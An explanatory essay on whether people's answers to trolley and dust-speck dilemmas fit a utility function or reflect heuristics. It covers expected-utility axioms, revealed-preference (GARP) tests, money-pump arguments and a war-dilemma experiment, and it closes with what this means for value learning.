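# Do trolley-style dilemmas reveal a utility function or only heuristics, and what follows for value learning

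## The dilemmas and the two readings of our answers

A sacrificial dilemma is a hypothetical choice in which harming some people is the only way to spare others. Moral philosophers have used such cases since the 1960s to work out when killing is permissible, and psychologists have since posed them to many thousands of people. The answers seem inconsistent. A large majority would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but far fewer would push one person in front of it to save the same five. Many people would also rather let strangers each suffer a moment's irritation, however many strangers there are, than let one person suffer years of torture.

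People answering these dilemmas may weigh several things at once, such as how many die and how they die, consistently enough that a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better-ranked options, could describe their answers. Alternatively, the answers may come from heuristics, simple rules of judgment that use only part of the relevant information and work well in the conditions in which they formed. On that view, evolution and upbringing gave us rules for ordinary life, and the dilemmas trigger them in situations that ordinary life rarely contains.

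### The switch case and the footbridge case

The trolley problem comes from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which examines a principle from Catholic ethics that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless he produces a culprit for some crime. The judge can save them only by framing and executing an innocent man. Each choice trades one life for five, yet most of us would tell the driver to steer toward the one man and are appalled by the judge's plan. Foot argued that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge,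 however, would injure someone in order to help others, and she held that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) reworked cases from her 1976 paper, and most later work follows her versions. In the switch case, the driver has fainted, and a bystander can pull a switch that diverts the trolley from five people to one. Replacing the driver with a bystander creates a problem for Foot, because a bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, he would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson judged that he may pull it.

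In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man, whose body is the only thing within reach that could stop the trolley. If you shove him over the railing, he will die and the five will live. Everyone Thomson asked said that shoving him would be impermissible. She thought the difference lay in the means of saving the five, since turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, while pushing a man off a bridge does, even if he somehow comes to no harm.

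Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put both cases to 70,000 people. They used Moral Machine, a website built mainly to collect judgments about self-driving cars that also offered the classic trolley cases. Visitors saw the cases in random order, with pictures, and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged over the countries, 81% said he should pull the switch and 51% said he should push. The researchers counted only visitors who had answered every case, so on average at least 30 in every 100 must have approved of the switch and rejected the push. Disagreement between people who always favor saving more lives and people who never do therefore cannot explain the gap.

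The cases differ in two ways that could explain these responses. On the footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas at the switch, the single victim's death is a side effect, since the five would survive even if he were not there. The footbridge case also involves what psychologists call personal force, meaning that the agent does the harm with his own muscles. Awad and colleagues also used a case, originally Thomson's, that separates these differences. The side track loops back toward the five, so the trolley would hit them from behind if the single person's body did not stop it. His body is now necessary to the rescue, but nobody touches him. Approval was 72%, between the rates for the switch and the footbridge.

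Personal force has its own effect on moral judgements. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, describe an experiment in which 59% approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trap door in front of the trolley, while 31% approved of pushing him by hand. In both cases, the man's body stops the trolley. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), which compared Eastern, Southern and Western countries, reports an effect of personal force in every cultural cluster.

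The order of approval (switch, then loop, then footbridge) held in all 42 countries and is about as solid as findings in this field get. The percentages are less reliable. Awad and colleagues relied on volunteers who visited a popular website, and of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32. The bare majority they found in favor of pushing is high compared with decades of research, which Caviola and Greene summarize as finding that most people disapprove. Awad and colleagues point to other data in which acceptance has risen among people born more recently, and say the makeup of their sample may also be responsible. The questions differ too. Thomson asked whether the act is permissible, while the website asked what the man should do, and a person can consistently think an act is permissible without thinking that anyone should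 do it.

### The dust-speck case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed the dust-speck case in a blog post in October 2007. The choice is between one person suffering fifty years of torture and 3^^^3 people each getting a dust speck in the eye, just large enough to notice. The specks have no further effects, such as making a driver blink at the wrong moment and crash.

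The notation stands for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows stack the powers:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows repeat the stacking, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, where each 3 is the exponent of the one below it. A tower of just four levels gives a number with more than three trillion digits, compared with about eighty digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

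Yudkowsky picked a number this large so that nobody would have to do any arithmetic. If a speck is bad at all, and the badness of many specks is the sum of their individual badness, then the specks are worse than the torture at any exchange rate between the two. He chose the torture on these grounds, and people still defend that choice, most recently Bentham's Bulldog (2026) in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. Most people choose the specks, according to Phil Goetz's essay *Human errors, human values*, though no survey on the scale of the trolley data supports this. Nobody pushes anyone here, and neither option uses a person as a tool, so the case isolates whether a small harm to enough people can ever outweigh a terrible harm to one, which the trolley cases don't test.

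### The two readings

On the utility-function reading, a person's answers express trade-offs that one function could describe. The person has a single ranking of the options and, in each dilemma, picks the one that ranks higher. This ranking weighs considerations against each other at set rates, so for that person a shove is justified only if it saves at least a certain number of lives.

The split between the switch and footbridge cases is consistent with a utility function. For example, the function could subtract 1 for every death and a further 6 if the agent pushes someone to his death.

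| Choice | Value of acting | Value of doing nothing | Higher-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case, five on the track | −1 | −5 | Pull the switch |
| Footbridge case, five on the track | −1 − 6 = −7 | −5 | Do not push |
| Footbridge case, ten on the track | −1 − 6 = −7 | −10 | Push |

With five people on the track, any penalty above 4 produces the familiar pair of answers. The bottom row contains the reading's substantive prediction. As the number on the track grows, a person with this function must switch from refusing to push to being willing to push, and the number at which she switches must be consistent with her other answers.

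On the heuristics reading, the answers come from rules that respond to features of a case, such as pushing, with no single ranking behind them. Different features trigger different rules, and the answer depends on which rule prevails. Caviola and Greene favour an account of roughly this kind for the footbridge case. They attribute the refusal to push to a feeling that past experience has attached to the act of pushing, and approval to deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits.

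An invented example shows how rules can lead a person to choices that each sound reasonable alone but together give no ranking. A trolley is heading for five people. Between doing nothing and pushing one man onto the track, she does nothing, because she will not lay hands on anyone. Between doing nothing and opening a trap door that drops two people in front of the trolley, she opens it, because she touches no one and two deaths are fewer than five. Between the trap door and the push, she pushes, because both options put someone on the track and pushing kills fewer. She therefore prefers doing nothing to pushing, pushing to the trap door, and the trap door to doing nothing, and no three numbers can be ordered that way.

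On the utility-function reading, such a circle can occur only as a slip, whereas the heuristics reading allows it without guaranteeing it, since the rules may happen to produce consistent choices. The trolley percentages cannot decide between the readings, however many people respond, because one answer to the switch case and one to the footbridge case are compatible with both. A test needs many related choices from the same person.

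### A utility function does not make anyone a utilitarian

The word "utility" causes much confusion here. Utilitarianism is a moral theory that, in Caviola and Greene's breakdown, counts everyone's interests equally, requires the most good possible, evaluates acts only by their consequences, and measures consequences by the sum of well-being. A utility function carries none of these commitments. It can give weight to how a death comes about. The function in the table ranks five deaths above one death by pushing, which a utilitarian would not do if the deaths were all that was at stake. A preference for the dust specks over the torture is also compatible with a utility function. The function might give a speck a value of exactly zero, or the badness of additional specks might shrink so fast that their total never reaches that of the torture.

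A commenter on *Human errors, human values* makes the mistake when arguing that any system that can choose between any two outcomes imposes a complete ordering on all of them and is "therefore utilitarian". Being able to choose in every pair does not guarantee an ordering, because the woman with the trap door can do so and has none. Nor does an ordering have to be utilitarian, since the function in the table yields one and is not utilitarian.

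Thomson's slogan "Rights trump utilities" can mislead in the same way. By utilities she meant the total good that an act would do, so she was rejecting utilitarianism. Someone who agrees with her may still have a utility function that counts infringing a right heavily against an act. Thomson also thought that rights vary in strength. She considered a bystander who can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the person on the side track, and she conceded, with some reluctance, that so trivial a property right probably does not rule out using it. A utility function can easily give large weights to some rights and small weights to others. Psychologists have added to the confusion by calling any choice of the option with the best total outcome a "utilitarian judgment", even when the person gave no thought to the general good.

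### Three questions

People arguing about the two readings often conflate three questions that can have different answers. Can a utility function describe our responses to the dilemmas? Does something in the mind compute that function? Should anyone be guided by it?

Suppose a man follows two rules. He never lays hands on anyone, and otherwise he keeps deaths as few as possible. He counts deaths, but he never weighs pushing someone against saving lives. A utility function can still describe his answers if its penalty for pushing is large enough to outweigh the lives at stake in every case we give him. So if an experiment finds that people's answers fit a utility function, that is evidence that a ranking lies behind them, but simple rules could still have produced the ranking.

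Even if a utility function describes a person's answers, whether anyone should act on it is a separate question. Someone who consistently counts a foreigner's life as worth half a compatriot's may give answers that a function describes perfectly, and may even work out each answer by multiplying. Few of us would conclude that he, or anyone acting for him, should continue to do so. Inconsistency does not settle whether a person's answers should guide action either, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may still be right about some of those pairs.

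This matters in practice for value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from their choices, judgments or words so that a machine can act on it. Dilemmas are useful evidence because they force trade-offs that everyday behaviour seldom reveals, between lives or between a great harm and many small ones. But how the machine should interpret the answers depends on all three questions. A refusal to push might reflect something people care about, or a misfiring rule that they would want the machine to ignore. Goetz thought it pointless to build human values into machines until someone finds a general way to tell a value from an error.

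## What consistency with a utility function requires

A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two options, she finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z. With a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough. Each option's score can be the number of options on the list that she finds it at least as good as, and these scores reproduce her ranking. With infinitely many options, some rankings satisfy both conditions but cannot be represented by a utility function, a problem that comes up again in the discussion of dust specks.

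The woman with the trap door satisfies completeness but violates transitivity. Violations of completeness are harder to spot. Suppose a man has no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album. If he is indifferent, he should prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If he still has no preference, he has what the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to assign the album the same number as the egg both with and without the dollar, and he prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

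Someone could be stuck in the same way between torture for one person and dust specks for a billion, and still be stuck after we remove a speck. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, the data will look as though she had a preference. Thornley warns against inferring a preference from a forced choice, since the person may choose arbitrarily. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly objects to modelling human values with utility functions, because those values may have no common measure.

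### Choices that involve risk

When every outcome is certain, only the order of the numbers matters. The previous section's table used −1, −5, −7 and −10, but −1, −2, −3 and −4 would have produced the same choices. The table is therefore no reason to think that pushing one man to his death is seven times as bad as letting the trolley kill one. To give the sizes of the numbers a meaning, we have to ask how someone chooses between gambles.

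In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. According to their theorem, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as a person does if and only if her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

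Independence concerns adding the same alternative to two options. If she prefers X to Y, she must also prefer a gamble that yields X with probability p and otherwise Z to a gamble that yields Y with probability p and otherwise Z. Many people violate this. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example about money that works just as well with lives. A rescue coordinator prefers saving 100 people for certain to a one-in-two chance of saving 300, because she does not want to risk saving nobody. But if the rescue boat has only a two-in-three chance of arriving, the options become a two-in-three chance of saving 100 and a one-in-three chance of saving 300. Now she might save nobody either way, so she prefers to try for the 300. Let u be her utility function, with u(0) = 0. Her first preference requires

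u(100) > ½ u(300),

and multiplying both sides by two thirds gives

⅔ u(100) > ⅓ u(300),

which contradicts her second preference. No utility function can give her both.

Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must prefer Y to a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is large enough, and prefer the gamble when that chance is small enough. Let X be nobody coming to harm, Y one dust speck in one eye, and Z fifty years of torture. Continuity requires her to accept some tiny probability of the torture to avoid the speck, and anyone who would refuse at every probability violates it.

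Someone who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function in which only the zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If the numbers in the earlier table are such utilities, and zero stands for nobody dying, she would be indifferent between one ordinary death for certain and a one-in-seven chance of pushing a man to his death, with nobody dying otherwise. But sacrificial dilemmas usually stipulate that every outcome is certain, so answers to them seldom test independence or continuity.

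### Testing a series of choices

Nobody can inspect a person's whole ranking, so economists who study shoppers assume that a shopper likes what she bought at least as much as anything else she could afford. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to judgments about an imaginary war in which sparing more civilians means that more soldiers die. Each option is a bundle of c million civilians spared and s million soldiers saved, and the circumstances of the war serve as prices.

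In a small example of the same kind, a woman chooses a bundle (c, s), which spares c million civilians and saves s million soldiers. Scenario A allows any bundle with 2c + s up to 8, and scenario B allows any bundle with c + s up to 6. She chooses (3, 2) in A and (1, 5) in B.

| Bundle (c, s) | 2c + s in scenario A (limit 8) | c + s in scenario B (limit 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 8, chosen | 5, available with room to spare |
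| (1, 5) | 7, available with room to spare | 6, chosen |

In A she could have had (1, 5), or even (1, 6), which saves another million soldiers and the same number of civilians. Since she chose (3, 2), she finds it at least as right as (1, 6), and therefore better than (1, 5). In B she chose (1, 5) when she could have had (3, 3), so she finds (1, 5) at least as right as (3, 3), and therefore better than (3, 2). Her choices place (3, 2) and (1, 5) each above the other, which no ranking can do.

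The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out conflicts like this one. A person has revealed x to be at least as good as y if she chose x when y was available, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. GARP then requires that she never choose y when x was strictly within the limit on what she could choose. If x lay exactly on the limit, choosing y does not violate GARP, because she might be indifferent between the two.

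The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, in scenarios with linear limits like these, any finite series of choices that satisfies GARP fits a utility function. The function assigns each choice at least as much utility as any available alternative, and it can be continuous and rise with every additional life. No function on which more lives are always better can fit choices that violate GARP.

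His proof constructs the function. Suppose the woman had chosen (4, 2) in B instead. She could have had (3, 2) there with room to spare, but (4, 2) was out of reach in A, where 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 exceeds the limit of 8. Her choices no longer conflict, and one function that fits them is

u(c, s) = the smaller of 2c + s − 8 and c + s − 5.

In A, the first expression is at most 0, so u is also at most 0, and (3, 2) reaches that maximum. In B, the second expression is at most 1, so u is also at most 1, and (4, 2) reaches that maximum. Other functions would fit these two choices equally well, so passing the test does not determine her rates of exchange between civilians and soldiers.

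The test can detect inconsistent choices only because it assumes that more lives are better. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that without an assumption like this, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any choices, since a person who is indifferent between all the bundles may pick any of them. The assumption seems safe when lives are at stake, because few people would let another million soldiers die for no benefit.

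Someone who follows a simple rule, such as always sparing as many civilians as possible, also satisfies GARP. Guzmán and colleagues recount that an earlier GARP experiment could not use economists as a control group, because many of them chose the same extreme option every time to avoid embarrassing violations. Consistency is therefore most informative when a person makes compromises that vary with the circumstances, and makes enough choices that she could have contradicted herself.

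### How finely to describe an outcome

The function in the earlier table fits approval of the switch and rejection of the push because its outcomes include "killed by pushing". If outcomes consisted only of numbers of deaths, the same answers would be inconsistent, because both cases offer a choice between one death and five. Whether a person's answers are consistent therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

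Philosophers call this move consequentializing. It takes a moral theory that appears to depend on something besides consequences, such as a prohibition on pushing, and includes that factor in the consequences. James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that any moral theory can be recast this way. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) that for any plausible theory, some ranking of outcomes yields the same verdicts about which acts are permissible. The ranking may have to differ from agent to agent. If I may not push one man even to stop two other people from each pushing someone, then my own push has to rank as worse than their two in my ranking.

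Campbell Brown objected in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that not every moral theory can be represented as a form of consequentialism. If consequentialism requires a single ranking for everyone, the prohibition I just described can't be represented this way. Neither can a theory on which a person can face a choice where every option is wrong, since a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one option at the top.

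A utility function can fit any set of answers to dilemmas if the outcomes are described finely enough, which is a problem for anyone trying to learn from those answers. In the example of the woman with the trap door, we could treat "pushing when the alternative is doing nothing" and "pushing when the alternative is the trap door" as different outcomes, and split doing nothing and opening the trap door in the same way. Her three choices would then involve six outcomes, each occurring only once. A utility function that assigns 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each one she rejected fits her choices perfectly. The same method would have worked if she had made the opposite choice in all three pairs, and the resulting function can't be used to predict her choice in a fourth.

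Goetz embraces this flexibility in another forum post, *Morality is not about willpower*. He argues that, whatever the brain is doing, we can fit a utility function to behaviour as closely as we like by adding parameters, apart from some random error. In his view, we derive the function from behaviour, and it doesn't cause that behaviour. He also says that people whose behaviour no utility function can model have no use for advice on rationality, but if enough parameters will fit any behaviour, there are no such people.

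A good fit is stronger evidence for a model when a few parameters have to account for many choices. In the earlier table, the penalty for pushing is a single number that applies to every push. If a person refuses to push one man to save five, her penalty must be above 4. If she then pushes one man to save four, it must be below 3. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so these two answers would refute the model.

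John Broome proposed a more principled limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. These preferences look circular. If it is reasonable to care about being a coward, though, staying home after turning down a mountain trip is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, and the preferences are not circular.

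Broome's rule probably allows "killed by pushing" as a distinct outcome, since many people think the way a person dies matters morally, but it would not allow us to split outcomes by the color of the switch. The woman with the trap door is a harder case, because in her third choice, between pushing one person and dropping two, she will put somebody on the track whatever she does. Foot gave this reason for letting the tram driver kill the one man. If Foot is right, pushing when somebody must go onto the track is a different outcome from pushing when nobody has to. The woman could then consistently rank the first kind of push highest, followed by the trap door, doing nothing and the second kind of push.

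So whether her answers are inconsistent depends on whether Foot's distinction can justify a preference, and no axiom settles that. Broome's rule keeps the consistency test from being empty, but anyone who applies it has to make moral judgments before calling someone inconsistent. An experimenter who counts only deaths has also made a moral judgment, that nothing else about a death gives a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

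### Money pumps

The best-known argument that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms is that people who violate them will pay for things they could have had for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which carries less prestige for only slightly more money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the difference in pay is large. The dean lets her trade the full professorship for the assistant post, then for the associate post, and then for the full professorship again, charging $20 each time. She welcomes every trade and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

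This version assumes that she treats each trade as if it were her last. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that she could look ahead at the whole sequence and plan accordingly. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, so he constructs one that works against people who look ahead. Suppose the dean announces his offers beforehand. He will first let the professor pay $20 to keep her full professorship and end the discussion. If she declines, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she declines again, for the assistant post.

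She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post because she prefers it to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. She pays as long as she prefers the full professorship to the associate post by more than $20, even though she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by turning down all three offers.

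The rescue coordinator, who violates independence, can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose the boat already has orders to attempt the risky rescue if it arrives, which is the plan she prefers at first. She knows that once it arrives, she will want to change the orders and save 100 people for certain. To stop herself, she would pay to make the orders irrevocable, although she could have had the same plan for free by leaving the orders alone. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. The argument that it is irrational to reject even the smallest risk of torture to avoid a dust speck is therefore weaker than the argument against the professor.

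Few people will ever meet such a dean, but this does not affect the argument. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, since being rational should not depend on luck. The professor might reply that having the full professorship minus $20 is a different and worse outcome when she could have kept the $20, and that she likes it less than the associate post. She would then decline the first offer. Gustafsson answers with a rule much like Broome's, under which two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it would be irrational for her to care about a missed chance to keep the money.

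Thornley disputes the argument for completeness. He rejects a claim common among AI safety researchers, that theorems prove any agent without a utility function will sometimes choose a strategy that leaves it worse off by its own standards. He points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they need assumptions that one can reject.

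Suppose the man with the egg and the album starts with the egg and a dollar. He has no preference between that and the album, so he may swap. He also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so he may swap again and lose a dollar for nothing. But his preferences don't require the second swap. Thornley suggests that he adopt a policy of never choosing an option that he likes less than one he has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, he would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If he knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences, the policy protects him from every money pump of this kind without ever requiring him to act against a preference.

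Gustafsson rejects policies like this because he holds that only the options still open to a person should guide her choice. When the man decides whether to give up the album, he can no longer get the egg with the dollar, so on this view that option is as irrelevant as a sunk cost. Gustafsson uses this premise to build a more elaborate money pump that forces a person with a preferential gap to pay. But the premise is hard to defend to someone who has a gap. He prefers neither option, so he loses nothing by considering his past choices and can save a dollar. Thornley can block the inference from exploitation to completeness just by showing that a person with gaps can avoid exploitation. He does not need the stronger case against completeness itself that a commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* asks for.

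The case against circular preferences, the kind of inconsistency that GARP detects, is stronger than the case against gaps. The professor could adopt Thornley's policy too, and it would save her the $20. But once she had turned down the associate post, she could not take the assistant post at the last offer under the policy, because she likes it less than the associate one. She would have to keep the full professorship even though she prefers the assistant post, whereas the man with the album never has to act against a preference. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences also does not depend on completeness, so it still stands if Thornley is right.

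Even a successful money pump doesn't show how to fix the inconsistency. The professor can break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences. The woman with the trap door, if hers is a real circle, could start pushing people to save five, stop opening trap doors, or drop two people rather than push one. Any of these changes would make her consistent, but the axioms don't determine which one is right.

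## An experiment in which moral judgments passed a consistency test

Guzmán and colleagues designed their imaginary war to give participants a series of related choices, which the usual trolley cases lack. Participants could choose a compromise, and they answered the same question 21 times as the terms of the tradeoff changed, giving enough data for a demanding GARP test.

The team wanted to test a theory about where moral judgments come from. They imagine a forager who has caught too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother. His neighbor has ten fish and refuses to give him as many as he needs. Stealing from her feels wrong, but so does neglecting his brother, and taking three of the ten might feel like the best answer. The team argues that our ancestors met such conflicts constantly, and that partly meeting two obligations often left them better off, in evolutionary terms, than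 neglecting one to satisfy the other. Cosmides, Guzmán and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, argue that the mind has separate systems for dealing with relatives, trading partners, allies and rivals, rather than a single moral faculty, and that these systems can produce conflicting judgments about what to do.

On this theory, a "moral trade-off system" settles the disagreements. It weighs the conflicting goods and builds a rightness function, a utility function that ranks options by how morally right they feel. It also works out which options are available and picks the highest-ranked one. All of this happens unconsciously, so the forager notices only that taking three fish feels right. The function lasts as long as the problem does and then fades from memory. Economists often say only that people behave as if they were maximizing a function, but Guzmán and colleagues claim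 that the function exists in the person's mind.

### The war dilemma

Country A is certain to win its war against Country B and must decide how to end it. If it fights only B's army, many soldiers will die, about half of them on each side, but almost no civilians will. If it bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. Country A can also combine the two approaches.

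In one scenario, fighting without bombing kills 6 million soldiers. Bombing saves them all but kills 4 million civilians, so each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers. Participants chose among five options, and the researchers had rounded the numbers in them to the nearest million.

| Civilians killed (millions) | Soldiers killed (millions) | Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) |
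|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Participants were asked to choose the combination that felt morally right, which might differ from the one they thought was right. Across the 21 scenarios, between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so killing as many civilians as possible always minimized total deaths. Fifteen scenarios had at least one intermediate option, while the other six offered only the two extremes, as the trolley cases do.

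The team recruited 1,745 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2016 and paid each $1 for a session of about 15 minutes. Everyone answered all 21 scenarios twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war (845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (900 participants). Guzmán and colleagues call these versions "frames", but comparing them doesn't test for a framing effect, because they differ in morally relevant facts as well as wording.

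The intermediate options also let the team test a prediction it drew from Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which explains judgments about the footbridge case in terms of emotion and reasoning. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that people experience the emotion as an absolute demand, which they cannot trade against other values. If so, people facing the war dilemma should choose one extreme or the other, and a compromise only by accident.

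### What people chose

Seventy-one percent of participants compromised in at least one of the two versions they saw. In the baseline version, 64% compromised, 17% saved all the soldiers every time, 14% spared all the civilians every time, and 6% switched between the extremes. In each version, 85% of the people who compromised did so at least three times, and the average was about nine, so stray clicks cannot explain the compromises.

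Participants also chose to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death would save more soldiers. In the six scenarios without a middle option, more people sacrificed the civilians as the number of soldiers saved per civilian rose. People following an absolute rule against killing civilians would not respond this way, although the minority who spared every civilian every time could have been following such a rule.

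To test individuals for consistency, the researchers counted GARP violations. A violation can involve several scenarios at once, as in an example from their supplementary material. Write (c, s) for c million civilians spared and s million soldiers saved, and suppose a woman answers three scenarios like this:

- She chooses (2, 2) when she could have had (1, 4).
- She chooses (1, 3) when she could have had (0, 7).
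- She chooses (0, 7) when she could have had (2, 3).

She ranks (2, 2) at least as high as (1, 4) in her first choice, (1, 3) at least as high as (0, 7) in her second, and (0, 7) at least as high as (2, 3) in her third. But (1, 4) beats (1, 3) because it saves another million soldiers, and (2, 3) beats (2, 2) for the same reason, so her rankings form a circle. Each of the five bundles ranks both above and below every other, and even above itself. The researchers count each such contradiction as a violation. This circle contains 15, and a person can make up to 152 over 21 scenarios.

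In the baseline version, 71% of participants made none. In each of the other two versions, the figure was 77% or 78%. To find out how impressive this was, the team simulated four kinds of participant:

- Random responders choose blindly from each menu.
- Incentive followers answer each scenario by copying a randomly selected participant's answer to it. They respond to the rate of exchange just as the sample does on average, but no single ranking connects their answers.
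- One-slip agents copy all the answers of a participant who made no violations, except for one answer that the computer changes at random.
- Accidental compromisers copy a consistent participant who chose only extremes, and the computer then inserts compromises at random, about as often as real people made them. They stand in for a dual-process mind that always aims for an extreme.

| Baseline version | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
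|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Participants who switched between extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Random responders | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Incentive followers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| One-slip agents | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Accidental compromisers | 39% | 62% | 3 |

The headline figure of 71% overstates the participants' consistency, because nearly a third of them gave the same extreme answer every time and so could not fail the test. The second row is more informative because it covers people who compromised, and they had plenty of chances to contradict themselves. Of these, 59% never did, compared with 39% of agents who were perfectly consistent apart from one slip.

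The test is hardest for people who make six or seven compromises, where random choices produce a median of 63 violations. At that level, 90% of real participants in the baseline version made seven violations or fewer, compared with 27% of the accidental compromisers. Most people in this experiment had some stable way of trading off civilians against soldiers.

### The function that fits the average answers

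Guzmán and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to each group. They averaged everyone's answers to each scenario and fitted a function to the averages:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the choice responds to the rate of exchange. The estimates of σ were close to 2 in every version. With σ = 2, the function simplifies to

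v(c, s) = √(αc) + √((1−α)s).

Because of the square roots, each additional life on one side adds less than the one before, which favors compromise. A function that added up the survivors would always save every soldier.

Take the scenario above, with 4 million civilians or 6 million soldiers to save, and ignore the rounding. Each civilian spared costs 1.5 soldiers, so s = 6 − 1.5c. At the best point on this line, sparing one more civilian must add exactly as much to v as losing 1.5 soldiers takes away. This requires

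s/c = 1.5² × (1−α)/α.

In the baseline version α was 0.61, so s is about 1.44 times c. Substituting this into s + 1.5c = 6 gives c ≈ 2.04 and s ≈ 2.94. This solution spares a little over half of the civilians and saves a little under half of the soldiers. Repeating the calculation for the other versions, with σ still at 2, shows how far the answers moved.

| Version | Weight on civilians (α) | Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) |
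|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.56 | 3.66 |
| Baseline | 0.61 | 2.04 | 2.94 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.91 | 1.64 |

The weights are easier to interpret as exchange rates. When equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, one more civilian is worth 1.25 more soldiers under the baseline function. If the soldiers are volunteers, one more civilian is worth two more soldiers.

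But the function describes an average, so it can't show how any one participant decided. An average of about 2 million civilians spared could come from people who all chose the middle or from a group split between the extremes. Rounding to the five options participants saw also hides differences between the three versions. The function's best option is 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers in each, even though its ideal point moves a long way. The evidence about individuals comes from the GARP test.

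### The exchange with Greene

Greene replied in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment ...* (2023), a letter to the journal. He mainly argued that the theory leaves room for compromises. He also argued that it allows people to respond to incentives, and cited an earlier paper in which he and Amitai Shenhav proposed that the brain integrates emotional aversion with an assessment of the benefits.

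In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had not disputed their central finding, that people's compromises respect GARP. They pointed out that he and Cushman had distinguished an alarm-like emotion, which forbids harm outright, from a "currency" emotion, which people can weigh against other things, and had called for an experiment on the question. They also objected that the model in which the two assessments merge does not specify how many civilians should die and contains no process for finding the best option.

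The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that killing civilians triggers an alarm, a demand that people cannot trade off against other considerations. If it did, most participants would not have repeatedly chosen to kill some civilians. Greene has since accepted, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), that his theory needs revision.

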